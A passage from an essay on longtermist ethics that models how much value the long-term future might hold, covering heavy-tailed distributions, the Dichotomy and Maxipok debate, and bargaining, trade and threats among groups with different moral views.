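The essay itself looks mainly at differences in scale. It considers three paths for a humanity that has become safe from extinction: staying on Earth, filling the galaxy with biological humans, or filling it with simulated minds, each for a billion years. The last path could hold so many more minds that, if value adds up and simulated minds count, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is better than a certainty of biological humans across the galaxy. The expected value of the future is then almost exactly

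*p* × *q* × *V*,

where *p* is the chance of becoming safe, *q* is the chance of then taking the path to simulated minds, and *V* is the value of that path. The average surviving future is worth about *q* times the best one, and the other two paths hardly affect the result. If *p* is 50% and *q* is 1%, adding one percentage point to *q* is worth fifty times as much as adding one to *p*. But for someone who thinks simulated minds have no moral worth, the path that dominates this calculation is worth nothing.

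Athowes doubts that futures come in a few separate kinds, and expects value to vary continuously unless there is a reason to expect several peaks. He finds such peaks plausible for resources but is quite uncertain about values and efficiency. The essay's author replies that values are probably the limiting factor, because strong forces push civilisations to gather resources and use them efficiently. He is less confident that civilisations converge on the best values.

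If he is right, resources and efficiency both end up close to their maximum, and the future's value depends almost entirely on the distribution of values. The average product is 1/8 if all three factors are uniform and independent, but 1/2 if only values vary and the other two are at their maximum. However, a uniform distribution implies that a randomly chosen set of values is, on average, about half as good as the best, which may be far too optimistic.

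### Heavy-tailed value per unit of resources

On a linear view, the value of a future is the sum of the value of its regions. Moorhouse and MacAskill infer that there must be some most efficient arrangement of resources, and that the best possible future repeats it as often as possible. The arrangement might be the size of a planet, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They think it very plausible that only a small fraction of the ways to use resources would be even half as efficient as the best one.

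They point out that wealth, city sizes, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes all follow heavy-tailed distributions. MacAskill adds that if an arrangement's value is the product of its performance on many dimensions, the distribution of value across arrangements will also be heavy-tailed.

How much this lowers the average depends on how heavy the tail is. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Call the standard deviation of the natural logarithm the spread, *s*. The average use of resources, divided by the use at the 99.99th percentile, is then

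exp(*s*²/2 − 3.72*s*).

| Spread | 99.99th-percentile use compared with the median use | Average use as a share of the 99.99th-percentile use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 times as good | 48% |
| 1 | 41 times as good | 4% |
| 3 | 70,000 times as good | 0.13% |

If every future put all of its resources to a single use, these shares would also be the average future's fraction of value. All three distributions are heavy-tailed in the technical sense, but the average is nearly 400 times as high in the first as in the last. So a heavy tail alone doesn't show that most futures are nearly worthless.

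The average use is worth the least relative to the 99.99th-percentile use at a spread of 3.72, where it is worth about 0.1% as much. At larger spreads, a few extremely good uses raise this share again. The median use's share keeps falling, so a typical future can be far worse than the average suggests.

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons why a plain lognormal distribution can't be quite right. A lognormal variable is always positive, but some uses of resources, such as those that create suffering, have negative value. Physics limits how much computation a unit of resources can support, and probably how much value it can produce, so the upper tail must end somewhere. The distribution should also have an extra cluster of uses at the top, because some people will try to do as much good as they can, and a much smaller cluster at the bottom.

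The cluster at the top could matter more than the shape of the tail. Suppose 5% of resources go to people who find the best use and carry it out. The average use is then worth at least 5% of the best, provided none of the other uses has negative value.

The same paper warns against inferring what is likely from what is possible. General Motors makes working cars even though almost no arrangement of matter is a working car. Similarly, almost every arrangement of matter is worthless, but that doesn't make a worthless future likely. We need to compare the best uses of matter with the uses that future people will probably choose.

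There is little evidence about how heavy-tailed the distribution of value is. Some people report that a few of their experiences were far more intense than the rest, which suggests a heavy tail. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasant feelings may do the same, which would suggest a lighter tail. Both could be true if pleasure grows slowly within one kind of experience but differs enormously between kinds.

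The paper also asks readers to choose between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives and a gamble. The gamble gives a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that are neutral on average. The guarantee seems better, or at least not clearly worse. This suggests that, by our present preferences, the best possible experience is not a thousand times better than the best we know. But people may fail to imagine how good it could be. Humans didn't evolve for happiness, so other kinds of minds might be capable of far more of it.

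### Uncertainty about the tail

We don't know how heavy the tail is, and Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this uncertainty strengthens their case. If we are merely uncertain whether the distribution has a heavy tail, our expected distribution has one. MacAskill cites economist Martin Weitzman's work on climate catastrophes as an example.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the spread is 0.2 and a 10% chance that it is 3, with the same median use in both cases. Extremely good uses are almost impossible unless the spread is 3, but a 10% chance of that spread makes them common enough to determine the far end of the combined distribution. Its 99.99th percentile is about 10,600 times as good as the median use, and its average is about 10 times as good. The average use is therefore worth about 0.09% of the 99.99th-percentile use, slightly less than if the spread were certainly 3. Even a 1% chance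 of the larger spread gives a ratio of only about 0.18%.

This calculation averages values first and then takes the ratio. If we instead take the ratio under each hypothesis and then average, we get 0.9 × 48% plus 0.1 × 0.13%, or about 44%. The two results differ by a factor of nearly 500, even though both methods assume the same uncertainty about the tail. The second method seems closer to what the fraction of value means, since the best feasible future depends on the probabilities of a very well-informed observer, who would presumably know how heavy the tail is.

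The first method also assumes that the median use is equally good under both hypotheses. If the best use were equally good instead, uncertainty wouldn't have this effect. The assumption may be reasonable for hypotheses about physical facts, such as what kinds of minds are possible. Applying it to rival moral theories requires a normalisation, and there is no agreement on which one is correct.

*Beyond Existential Risk* adds that the argument may prove too much. Someone might give some credence to the best use being ten times as good as ordinary ones, and less to its being a thousand or a hundred thousand times as good. If the stakes keep growing a hundredfold at each step while credence falls by a smaller factor, each more extreme hypothesis adds more to the expected value of the best use than the last, and the total grows without limit, as in the St Petersburg gamble. The paper takes this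 as a sign that such methods give too much weight to theories with an extreme upside.

### Dichotomy

If the tail is heavy enough, a future that used all its resources in one way would have either close to the highest possible value or close to none. Dichotomy is the claim that this pattern holds for the future in general. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi examine it in *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026) because it would support a rule of thumb that Bostrom calls Maxipok. Under this rule, people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

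To test the rule, MacAskill and Assadi split the benefit of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we avoid it, with catastrophe counted as zero. Write *P*₀ and *K*₀ for the baseline, where someone wastes the time or money they control, and *P*₁ and *K*₁ for the action. The gain in expected value is

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

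The first term comes from a better chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the second from a better future if we avoid it. The strong world government described earlier gains 0.01 on the first term and loses 0.05 on the second, so it makes the future worse by 0.04.

Under Dichotomy, almost every future that avoids catastrophe is in the upper cluster, so our actions hardly change *K*. The second term is therefore always small, and Maxipok is a good guide.

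One of the three arguments for Dichotomy that MacAskill and Assadi consider is that societies converge. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a civilisation good enough to reach, say, 1% of the possible value would go on to reach 90%. They compare this convergence to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape.

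They object that an immortal dictator could steer the future toward almost any outcome. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it to keep from changing. Less extreme societies could also misunderstand what is good, or be unable to undo earlier decisions.

Great wealth might still push people towards moral aims, even if their moral motives are weak. Suppose someone's utility is ln(*x*) + *y*/1000, where *x* is what she spends on herself and *y* is what she spends on moral aims. An extra unit adds about 1/*x* to her utility if she spends it on herself and 1/1000 if she spends it on moral aims, so she spends the first 1,000 units on herself and the rest on moral aims. The share she gives to moral aims is half if she has 2,000 units and 99.9999% if she has a billion.

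By the same reasoning, resources would go to any desire that doesn't level off with wealth. MacAskill and Assadi mention people who want to collect as much of the cosmos as possible, and people who each want to be the richest. People with moral motives could also be mistaken, and could spend vast wealth on endless temples to a favoured god. So the argument gives a reason to expect that wealthy people will pursue aims that don't level off, but not that those aims will be good.

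The next argument for Dichotomy is that value has a low ceiling, so nearly every surviving civilisation gets close to it. But the ceiling can't be so low that we are already there, or survival would have no enormous upside. Bads may also lack a ceiling, even if goods have one. MacAskill and Assadi imagine the solar system filled with beings in excruciating pain and argue that a hell ten times as large is plausibly ten times as bad. If so, a ceiling on goods would put many futures in one upper cluster, but the bad futures would stretch out in a long tail instead of forming a second cluster.

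The remaining argument is that the best uses of resources are extremely good. MacAskill and Assadi's version compares two groups of the positive uses that are likely in the future. The first group is uses less than 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile, and the second is uses at least 90% as efficient as the very best. The claim is that the first group's average efficiency is less than a thousandth of the second's. A lognormal distribution cut off at its 99.99th percentile would meet this test with a spread of 3 but not with a spread of 1 or 2. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether the claim is true.

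### Division among groups and uncertainty among theories

Even if the claim about the best uses is true, Dichotomy doesn't follow, because different groups may control different resources. Suppose a group that makes the best possible use of its resources controls a share *a* of the total, and everyone else's resources are worth a fraction *e* as much per unit. The value of the future, compared with one in which everybody makes the best use, is

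*a* + (1 − *a*) × *e*.

If *e* is 0.001 and *a* is 0.3, this comes to about 0.3. The smaller *e* is, the closer the result is to the group's share, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Individuals can also divide their resources between moral and selfish aims, so other intermediate values are possible. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* points out that interstellar distances may make star systems easier to defend than to attack, so the division between groups could last indefinitely, with each keeping its original territory.

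Division less clearly defeats Dichotomy if value has a low ceiling, because a small share of good uses might then be enough to reach it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that other groups might produce negative value, and that the value of the future would then depend on how much they produce.

Their other general reply is that we should be uncertain about all of this. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Dichotomy is true, with all futures worth almost exactly 0 or 1, and a 50% chance that value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. There is then a 40% chance that the future is worth between 0.1 and 0.9, so the combined distribution isn't dichotomous.

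A defender could answer that far more is at stake if Dichotomy is true, so we should give it more weight than its probability alone suggests. The defender might argue, for instance, that if societies don't converge on the good, there are no objective moral truths, and then nothing matters as much. MacAskill and Assadi reply that societies could fail to converge even if such truths exist, because people might ignore them. They grant that the defender's answer works better for extremely good best uses under some normalisations, but it then leads to ever more extreme hypotheses, as before.

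Their replies work well against Dichotomy as they define it, but Dichotomy is a very strong claim. One can defend the weaker claim that most events which lock in some feature of the future, and lead away from the best outcomes, leave less than a tenth of the value otherwise possible. This allows exceptions, such as a future in which two groups split the universe evenly and one uses its half well while the other wastes its half. If such exceptions are rare, avoiding existential catastrophe could still be a good guide to most decisions.

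Judging by the earlier models, the weaker claim is plausible if the tail is very heavy, but there is very little evidence about how heavy it is. In the product model, suppose an event fixes one of the five uniform factors at a random value below its average of 0.5. Only 10% of such events leave less than a tenth of the previous expected value. In the heavy-tail model, suppose an event fixes the use of all resources at random, and the use turns out worse than average. With a spread of 1, only about 5% of these events leave less than a tenth of the average value. With a spread of 3, about 82% do.

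The argument from division also depends on the number of groups. The value of the future can vary widely with two or three groups, but good and bad luck average out across very many independent ones. Suppose there are 100 independent groups with equal resources, each with a 10% chance of making the best use of its share and otherwise achieving almost nothing. If a future in which every group makes the best use of its share has a value of 1, the average value is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.03. A single group with the same chance would give the same average but a standard deviation of 0.30.

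With so many groups, surviving futures are all quite similar, but survival isn't all that matters, because people could still influence the average. Raising each group's chance from 10% to 11% would add as much expected value as raising humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 99%.

In this example, a future in which all 100 independent groups make the best use of their resources is far too unlikely to be the benchmark. The best feasible future is instead the one at the 99.99th percentile, where 23 groups do. The average future is then worth about 43% as much, and about 30% of futures are mostly great, even though 90% of resources usually go to waste.

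The result depends on the groups being independent, and groups that trade, argue and learn from each other wouldn't be. If there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that they all come to agree on the best use, the best feasible future is one where they do, and the average falls back to about 0.10. So a compromise future can look fairly good or quite poor by this measure, depending on whether universal agreement is practically impossible or just very unlikely.

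### The shape of the whole distribution

The product model and the lognormal model leave out futures worse than extinction. OscarD (2024), in *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*, draws three distributions that include them. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, he treats the value of the future as the value of the world at each moment, added up over time until extinction. He plots it on an arcsinh scale, which is roughly linear near zero and roughly logarithmic far from it in either direction. A value of a million appears at about 14.5 and a trillion at about 28.3, while their negatives appear at about −14.5 and −28.3. The step from zero to a million therefore looks about as large as the step from a million to a trillion, although the second is a million times larger.

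In one of his graphs, there is a significant chance of very bad futures, and the priority is to make them less likely or less bad. In another, bad futures are very unlikely but good ones vary enormously in value, so turning moderately good futures into astronomically good ones could be worth more than preventing extinction. A heavy tail would produce this pattern. The third graph, which resembles Dichotomy, has large probabilities of extinction and of a moderately good future, and almost no chance of anything astronomically good or bad. In that case, preventing extinction looks most important.

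OscarD says he hasn't found particularly strong arguments for any one shape and suspects that the choice rests largely on intuition. In the comments, he and Vasco Grilo disagree about which futures become more likely when we prevent extinction. Grilo argues that prevention mostly moves probability to worlds only slightly better than those where humanity dies out soon, and hardly raises the chance of astronomically valuable futures. OscarD replies that it is natural to assume the probability spreads over all the other futures, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. On OscarD's assumption, a future saved from extinction is worth as much on average as any other future in which humanity survives, while on Grilo's it is worth almost nothing in comparison.

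## Bargaining models of a compromise future

When groups with different values share the future, the simplest outcome is that they divide the resources and each group uses its share as it likes. As the earlier calculation for divided resources showed, a group with a linear view keeps a fraction of value roughly equal to its share of the resources, provided it sees little value in what the others do.

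Bargaining can make a compromise future better or worse. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if mostly-great futures are a narrow target, we will most likely reach one through trade between people who aim at what is really good and people who want other things, though this works only under the right conditions. How much trade can add depends on how quickly each group is satisfied, and on whether the groups want the same resources.

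### When one group is easily satisfied

Suppose most people would consider a common-sense utopia near-best, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that the majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and the utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies. There are about 20 billion of these, so the utilitarians give up only about one part in 20 billion of their best future. The majority also gives up almost nothing, so both groups get a near-best future by their own standards.

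Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe a similar deal between humans and digital minds. They think that some digital minds could get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources, and they call these minds super-beneficiaries. They compare three policies:

| Policy | Resources for humans | Resources for super-beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% |
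| B | 0% | 100% |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% |

For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. From an ordinary human perspective, Shulman and Bostrom think C may be more than 90% as desirable as A, because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich. The utilitarian figure follows from the division of resources, but the human figure is a judgement about how much people need to have enough. If the resources were the 20 billion reachable galaxies, humans would still have two million of them under C. That would be plenty for anyone content with one galaxy, but a human who values resources linearly would consider C only 0.01% as good as A.

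Shulman and Bostrom think the harder part of such a deal is stopping either side from overriding the other's interests later, when digital minds may outnumber and outpace humans. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that live very well and want to uphold the arrangement. But it may be wrong to engineer minds to consent, and people would probably object to engineering children in the same way.

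The easily satisfied group must also not mind what happens elsewhere. Some people might consider galaxies full of simulated bliss bad rather than worthless. If they also total goods and bads separately and cap the goods at a low level, a perfect Milky Way can't make up for the bads they see everywhere else.

### When both groups have linear views

Two groups with linear views and equal shares keep about 0.5 each if they want different things from the same resources. They can't both keep almost everything, because each group values additional resources just as much however many it already has. But they may be able to create hybrid goods, which are uses of resources that both groups rate highly. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, hedonists, who care only about bliss, could join a group that cares mainly about wisdom to build a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise.

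Suppose each group's favourite use of a unit of resources is worth 1 by its own standards and nothing by the other group's. A hybrid use is worth *a* to one group and *b* to the other. Both groups can then do better than under plain division if, and only if,

*a* + *b* > 1.

If the blissful and wise society is worth 0.8 to each group, both keep 0.8 instead of the 0.5 they would get apart, but if it is worth only 0.4 to each, they do better apart.

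*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives an example in which one agent wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as many staples as possible. The hybrid is a staple design with room for paperclips inside. The staple maker would lose nothing by including them, so *b* is 1 and any positive *a* is enough for a gain. The staple maker could also demand a larger share of the resources in exchange for including paperclips.

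Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that hybrid goods would help most pairs of linear views. They argue that if the most efficient use of resources is very specific on each view, a single use is unlikely to come close to the best on both. But such a use could be rare and still be available. Suppose one arrangement of matter in a million is more than half as good as the best on each view, and the two views' rankings are unrelated. Then one arrangement in a trillion is more than half as good as the best on both, and a civilisation that could search far more than a trillion arrangements would probably find one.

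So the stronger reason for doubt is that what makes a life excellent on one view can make it poor on another, in which case searching longer won't produce a good hybrid. For example, a hedonist and someone who values satisfied preferences agree today that good health improves a life. But Forethought suggests that a life increasingly optimised for pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss, with few meaningful preferences left to satisfy.

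Groups can also gain without hybrid goods if they need different resources. In another of Tomasik's examples, one group needs planets for their iron and carbon, while the other needs stars for their energy. Suppose each group gets 90% of its value from the resource it mainly needs and 10% from the other. If they split both resources evenly, each keeps 50% of the value it would get from having everything. If the first group takes all the planets and the second takes all the stars, each keeps 90%. Groups might also trade nearby galaxies for distant ones, resources now for resources later, or safe claims for risky ones. These gains shrink as the groups' needs become more alike.

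That is why people with similar views may gain least from trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a "narcissism of small differences" effect. In their example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob may have little to exchange, because they want the same resources and agree that nobody can worship both gods at once. Either of them could probably gain more by trading with Claudia.

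A small gain from trade doesn't necessarily mean a poor result. If Annie thinks Bob's worship is worth 0.4 as much as her own, an even split with him gives her 0.7, and trade may add nothing. If she sees no value in what Claudia does, an even split with Claudia gives her 0.5, and trade may raise this to 0.65. Annie gains more from trading with Claudia but ends up better off with Bob. Groups with similar views do badly only when each also sees little value in the other's choices. This could happen even between two hedonists, if they disagree about which physical structures produce the most pleasure.

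### When many groups have linear views

If *N* groups with linear views divide the resources equally, without hybrid goods or other useful trades, each keeps about 1/*N* of the value of its best future, or 0.01 with a hundred groups. Adding easily satisfied groups hardly changes these shares, provided each needs only a few galaxies and gives up the rest.

So if the correct moral view is linear, its value after trade depends mostly on how many resources its supporters have compared with everyone else whose wants never level off. Moorhouse and MacAskill say this is hard to know, but they roughly guess that people with altruistic preferences will be about ten times as common among people with approximately linear preferences as in the whole population when the bargaining happens. For example, if one person in a thousand is altruistic, about one in a hundred of those with linear preferences will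 be.

If all the altruists have linear preferences, this guess implies that about a tenth of the whole population does. The altruists' share rises tenfold because the other nine tenths want little. The factor could be larger, since people who care about what happens on a cosmic scale are rare today and unusually likely to be altruistic. It could also be smaller, since many more people in a very rich society might have wants, including selfish ones, that don't level off, and long reflection might lead more people to linear views. If everyone ended up with linear preferences, the altruists' share would still be 1 in *N*.

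The altruists also have to agree with each other. If they are a tenth of those with linear preferences but split evenly among five incompatible views, one of which is correct, the correct view gets only 2% of the resources. Its supporters would need to make up more than 5% of the whole population to get more than half, assuming the tenfold factor applies to them and everyone has equal resources.

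### Compromise instead of a fight

Groups might also fight for control of everything instead of dividing it, and a compromise would then remove the risk of getting nothing. Tomasik imagines two groups racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values everywhere. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if this eliminates most habitats. If each side has a 50% chance of winning, and victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

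The animal welfarists could instead propose to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that large animals don't depend on, and keeping some of every kind to preserve diversity. The ecologists might consider this about 60% as good as complete victory, so each side would get 60% of the value of complete victory for certain instead of an expected 50%.

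Tomasik draws this as a graph with one side's value on each axis. The expected results of a fight lie on a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100), and the odds of winning determine where on the line they fall. The possible compromises lie on a curve that bulges outwards, because each side can first give up what matters least to it. The gap between the curve and the line shows how much the two sides can gain by not fighting.

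If both sides have linear views and want mutually exclusive things from the same resources, the curve is also a straight line. In Tomasik's example, the paperclip maker would be indifferent between a guaranteed two thirds of the universe and a two-thirds chance of all of it. Compromise doesn't raise the average value of the future for either side, but it changes the odds of a near-best future. With even odds, a fight gives each side a 50% chance of a future worth 1 to it, whereas an even split guarantees each side a future worth 0.5.

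Some agents would lose by compromising. Suppose someone wants to turn all available matter into one happy brain, whose value grows with the square of its size. Half of the matter would be worth only a quarter as much as the whole, so they would prefer a 50% chance of getting all of it. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. At the other extreme, someone who only wants one immortal copy of herself would gain enormously from compromise, since she needs almost no resources but would very probably lose a fight.

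Many compromises are usually better than fighting for both sides, so they need some way to choose one. Tomasik uses a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which picks the compromise that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, and the possible compromises satisfy

*D* = 100 − *A*²/100,

where *D* is the value to the ecologists and *A* is the value to the animal welfarists. The rule maximises (*A* − 20) × (*D* − 80), which gives the animal welfarists about 33 and the ecologists about 89. Both do better than they would expect to do by fighting, but the weaker side still gets much less.

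This bargain depends on power, and it would be the same even if the weaker side had the correct moral view. Tomasik accepts this as unavoidable. He also points out that with more than two groups, some might leave the larger deal and make one among themselves. He adds that the main ways of extending bargaining rules to such cases can divide the gains differently. The models therefore predict a particular fraction of value only if we also assume a bargaining rule and a distribution of power.

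### The conditions for moral trade

The gains also depend on what would happen if the parties made no deal. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) calls this the default. He defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty in exchange for Paul giving up meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it.

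Trade can work even between direct opponents. Ord imagines that Rebecca and Christopher each plan to give $1,000 to campaigns on opposite sides of a gun control bill. The donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to send both to Oxfam, a charity they both support. This requires only that they share some other goal, and that neither thinks their own campaign is much more effective than the other's.

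To analyse such cases, Ord gives each option two scores, one for each party's moral view. Ideally, the parties would choose an option that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option is better on one view and at least as good on the other. Both parties must also prefer it to the default, or one of them will refuse.

If no simple option meets this condition, a lottery or a side payment might. For example, two people could do more good by working together on one project, but each would slightly prefer working alone to joining the other's project. They could toss a coin to choose the project, or they could pick one and have its owner redirect some of her donations to the other person's favourite charity. Two groups dividing galaxies could use the same methods.

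Ord considers insufficient trust the main practical obstacle and distinguishes two kinds of trust. Factual trust is confidence that the other side is keeping its promise, such as Paul's promise not to eat meat. Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other side wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. If Paul was already about to become a vegetarian, Victoria gains nothing from the trade. Regular checks and financial penalties can help with factual trust, but contracts do little for counterfactual trust.

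Moorhouse and MacAskill expect some of these obstacles to shrink, because superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad and find good trades with very little effort. That would mostly help with factual trust. A group could still exaggerate what it would otherwise do with its galaxies, unless the others had a reliable way to learn its plans.

People may also refuse to trade certain values. Tomasik notes that offering money for violating a sacred value can make people less willing to compromise, although they may give up one sacred value for another. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2025) studied attitudes to moral trade over fraught issues and concludes that it holds promise for improving welfare in polarised societies, but that the design of the exchange matters. He finds that people's religiosity and type of moral reasoning are both significant factors. These are attitudes among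 people today, so they are weak evidence about how future groups would divide galaxies.

Ord doubts that moral trade could bring gains as large as those of ordinary trade, which made cities and modern technology possible. He also sees no clear way to total or average the gains across moral theories. If trade made the outcome 10% better on every theory, that would be an answer. But if the gain were 10% on one theory and 90% on another, we couldn't combine the two figures without deciding how to weigh the theories and compare their units.

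### Whether an easily satisfied group would accept a small share

An online exchange about AI shows why it matters how a compromise divides resources. One participant argued in a post that, for total utilitarians, the chance of a fully utilitarian superintelligence matters far more than the chance of one that follows ordinary human values. They compared a future of ten billion happy humans around every reachable star to one in which an AI uses all available energy to produce good experiences, and estimated that the second would contain at least 10^15 times as much value.

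One commenter suggested that a partly utilitarian AI might be about half as good as a fully utilitarian one, and also more likely. Another replied that it would be orders of magnitude worse, because a very capable AI that optimises for anything else will produce little of what utilitarians want. The post's author initially agreed with the second commenter.

The first commenter described an AI that uses about half the reachable universe for utilitarian aims and about half for another value that also cares about scale, leaving a few planets for ordinary human values. By utilitarian standards, this future is about half as good as the best one. The post's author accepted the example and said that the post's framework was wrong. The author now thought that a partly utilitarian AI contributed more expected value than a fully utilitarian one, and that the strength of utilitarianism among the AI's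 values mattered most.

The two estimates describe different kinds of compromise. In the first, an AI puts some happy humans around every star, so it compromises on every use of resources, which can lose almost all of the value if value is heavy-tailed. In the second, an AI gives half of the stars entirely to one aim and so keeps half of the value by that aim's standards. The sceptical commenter agreed with this arithmetic but thought the second kind of AI was unlikely, because a superintelligence might have little moral uncertainty left or might follow whatever policy had majority support. The first commenter also became less sure that partly utilitarian AI was much more likely than fully utilitarian AI, so the remaining disagreement was largely about probabilities.

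The sceptic also doubted that an easily satisfied party would settle for little. If Alice cares about scale, Bob doesn't, and they have equal power, Bob might still demand half of everything. But the sceptic thought the two might find a more sophisticated deal that gives Bob extra security and Alice extra resources.

Nash's rule shows how much this depends on the default. Suppose Alice values her share linearly, while Bob values a share *y* at

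*y*/(*y* + 0.000001),

so that a millionth of the resources gets him halfway to his ceiling. If they would otherwise fight for everything with even odds, Bob expects only about 0.5, and a small guaranteed share is a huge improvement. The rule gives him about 0.1% of the resources, and both keep about 99.9% of the value of their best future.

If Alice and Bob would otherwise each keep half the resources, Bob would already have almost everything he wants. He would lose only about a thousandth of the value of his best future by giving Alice all but 0.1% of the resources, but he has no reason to do so unless she offers something in return. She might offer him better protection, or nearby stars in exchange for distant ones. In the deal over the Milky Way, the majority similarly gets a whole galaxy close to home. Without such an offer, Bob might keep billions of galaxies that add almost nothing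 to his future by his own standards, and Alice would get only half the value of her best future.

### Threats

To make a threat, one side commits to doing something the other considers bad unless the other makes concessions. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatening to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whatever Bob does, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. In an honest trade, both sides do at least as well by their own standards as they would have without each other.

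The line between the two is not always clear. Ord mentions that someone might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He thinks such perverse incentives could reduce the gains from moral trade but are unlikely to make things worse overall, since people would stop making offers if they thought their offers did harm. This argument is weaker when many people make offers separately, because each payment might be worthwhile for the person who makes it even if the payments together encourage more people to do what others dislike.

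A small amount of resources spent on carrying out threats can destroy a lot of value. Suppose a group with a linear view uses half of all resources as well as possible, so that its future would be worth 0.5 without threats. Other groups spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, and each unit spent this way does 100 times as much harm as a unit of the best use does good. The value of the future is then

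0.5 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.5.

By this group's standards, extinction would be better. With these weights, spending 0.5% of resources on threats would cancel all the good. If harm and good weighed the same, spending 1% on threats would reduce the value only from 0.5 to 0.49.

The weight of 100 is only illustrative. Harms might count for more because a moral view gives suffering extra weight, or because producing suffering takes far fewer resources than producing an equal amount of good. Even without such an imbalance, threats could destroy most of the value if groups spent a large part of their resources on carrying them out.

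Threats can also do damage when nobody carries them out. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who do. In the earlier example, a group that handed over four fifths of its half would keep 0.1. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that all groups would agree to a legal system that reliably prevents threats, or that such a system would be stable. They say they haven't studied the problem in depth and that there is little public writing on it, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely.

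### Which moral views keep most of their value

Moorhouse and MacAskill combine these points with the distinctions between moral views from their earlier essay. The table shows whether they think compromise and trade would lead to a mostly-great future. The middle column covers the case where groups spend a small but meaningful fraction of resources on carrying out threats.

| Moral view | With threats | Without threats |
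|---|---|---|
| Bounded, joint addition, bads don't weigh heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, joint addition, bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, separate addition | Unlikely, and possibly worse than extinction | Likely |
| Linear, bads don't weigh heavily | Uncertain, but unlikely unless the view fits well with others | Unlikely |
| Linear, bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely |

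On bounded views, a modest share of a huge civilisation is enough to bring the goods close to their limit, so the outcome depends mainly on the bads. If goods and bads are added up separately, threats could also bring the bads close to their limit. If the limit on bads is as far from zero as the limit on goods, the future would be worth nothing at best. If the limit on bads is much further from zero, or doesn't exist, the future would probably be worse than extinction.

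The optimistic verdicts assume a low ceiling, because a bounded view with a very high one behaves much like a linear view.

Preventing threats is also not quite enough for a bounded view with separate addition. A group might own digital minds as property because it finds them useful, without meaning to threaten anyone. If another group thinks this is as bad as a star system of misery, that second group could lose half of its future's value on the curve used earlier. Trade might solve the problem, since a group that gains little from the practice may give it up for something small in return. But the deals would have to remove almost everything the bounded view considers bad, across the whole reachable universe.

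Linear views do well only if their supporters control most of the resources or can create hybrid goods with the groups that do.

Moorhouse and MacAskill draw two practical conclusions from our uncertainty about which moral view is correct. The first is that preventing threats may be worth large sacrifices, because most of the views they consider are sensitive to threats. The second is that we could set aside resources for easily satisfied views with little loss by the standards of other views. Giving one galaxy to each of a thousand such views would reduce the value of the best future on a linear view by only one part in 20 million.

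### What could block a deal

Trade can help the correct moral view only if some of its supporters have something to trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore consider concentrated power a major obstacle. Suppose one person in a thousand holds the correct view, and those in power are a random sample of the population. With ten people in power, the chance that at least one of them holds that view is about 1%. With a thousand, the chance is 63%, and with ten thousand, it is nearly 100%.

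If the correct view is easily satisfied, this chance matters most, because one supporter with a small share might be enough. For a linear view, the average matters more. A single randomly chosen ruler has a one-in-a-thousand chance of holding the correct view, so the average is about 0.001 even if a ruler who held it would achieve the best possible future. If everyone has equal power and the tenfold guess is right, trade could raise the average to about 0.01. Concentrating power would therefore lose about nine tenths of the expected value in this example. People who seize power are unlikely to be a random sample, though, so the actual loss could be larger or smaller.

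Even when power is widely shared, a majority may be able to forbid what a minority values most. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill compares this to present drug laws. Most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelics, and he suggests that a hedonist could see this as a ban on some of the best goods money can buy. A future majority might similarly ban a kind of mind or experience that it merely finds strange, and the minority could then lose most of the value of its galaxies even if it kept all of them.

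Voting can also go wrong when people vote to show loyalty to their social group, without much thought about the result. Forethought points out that a procedure can be good at giving people what they want without being good at combining their best guesses about what is right.

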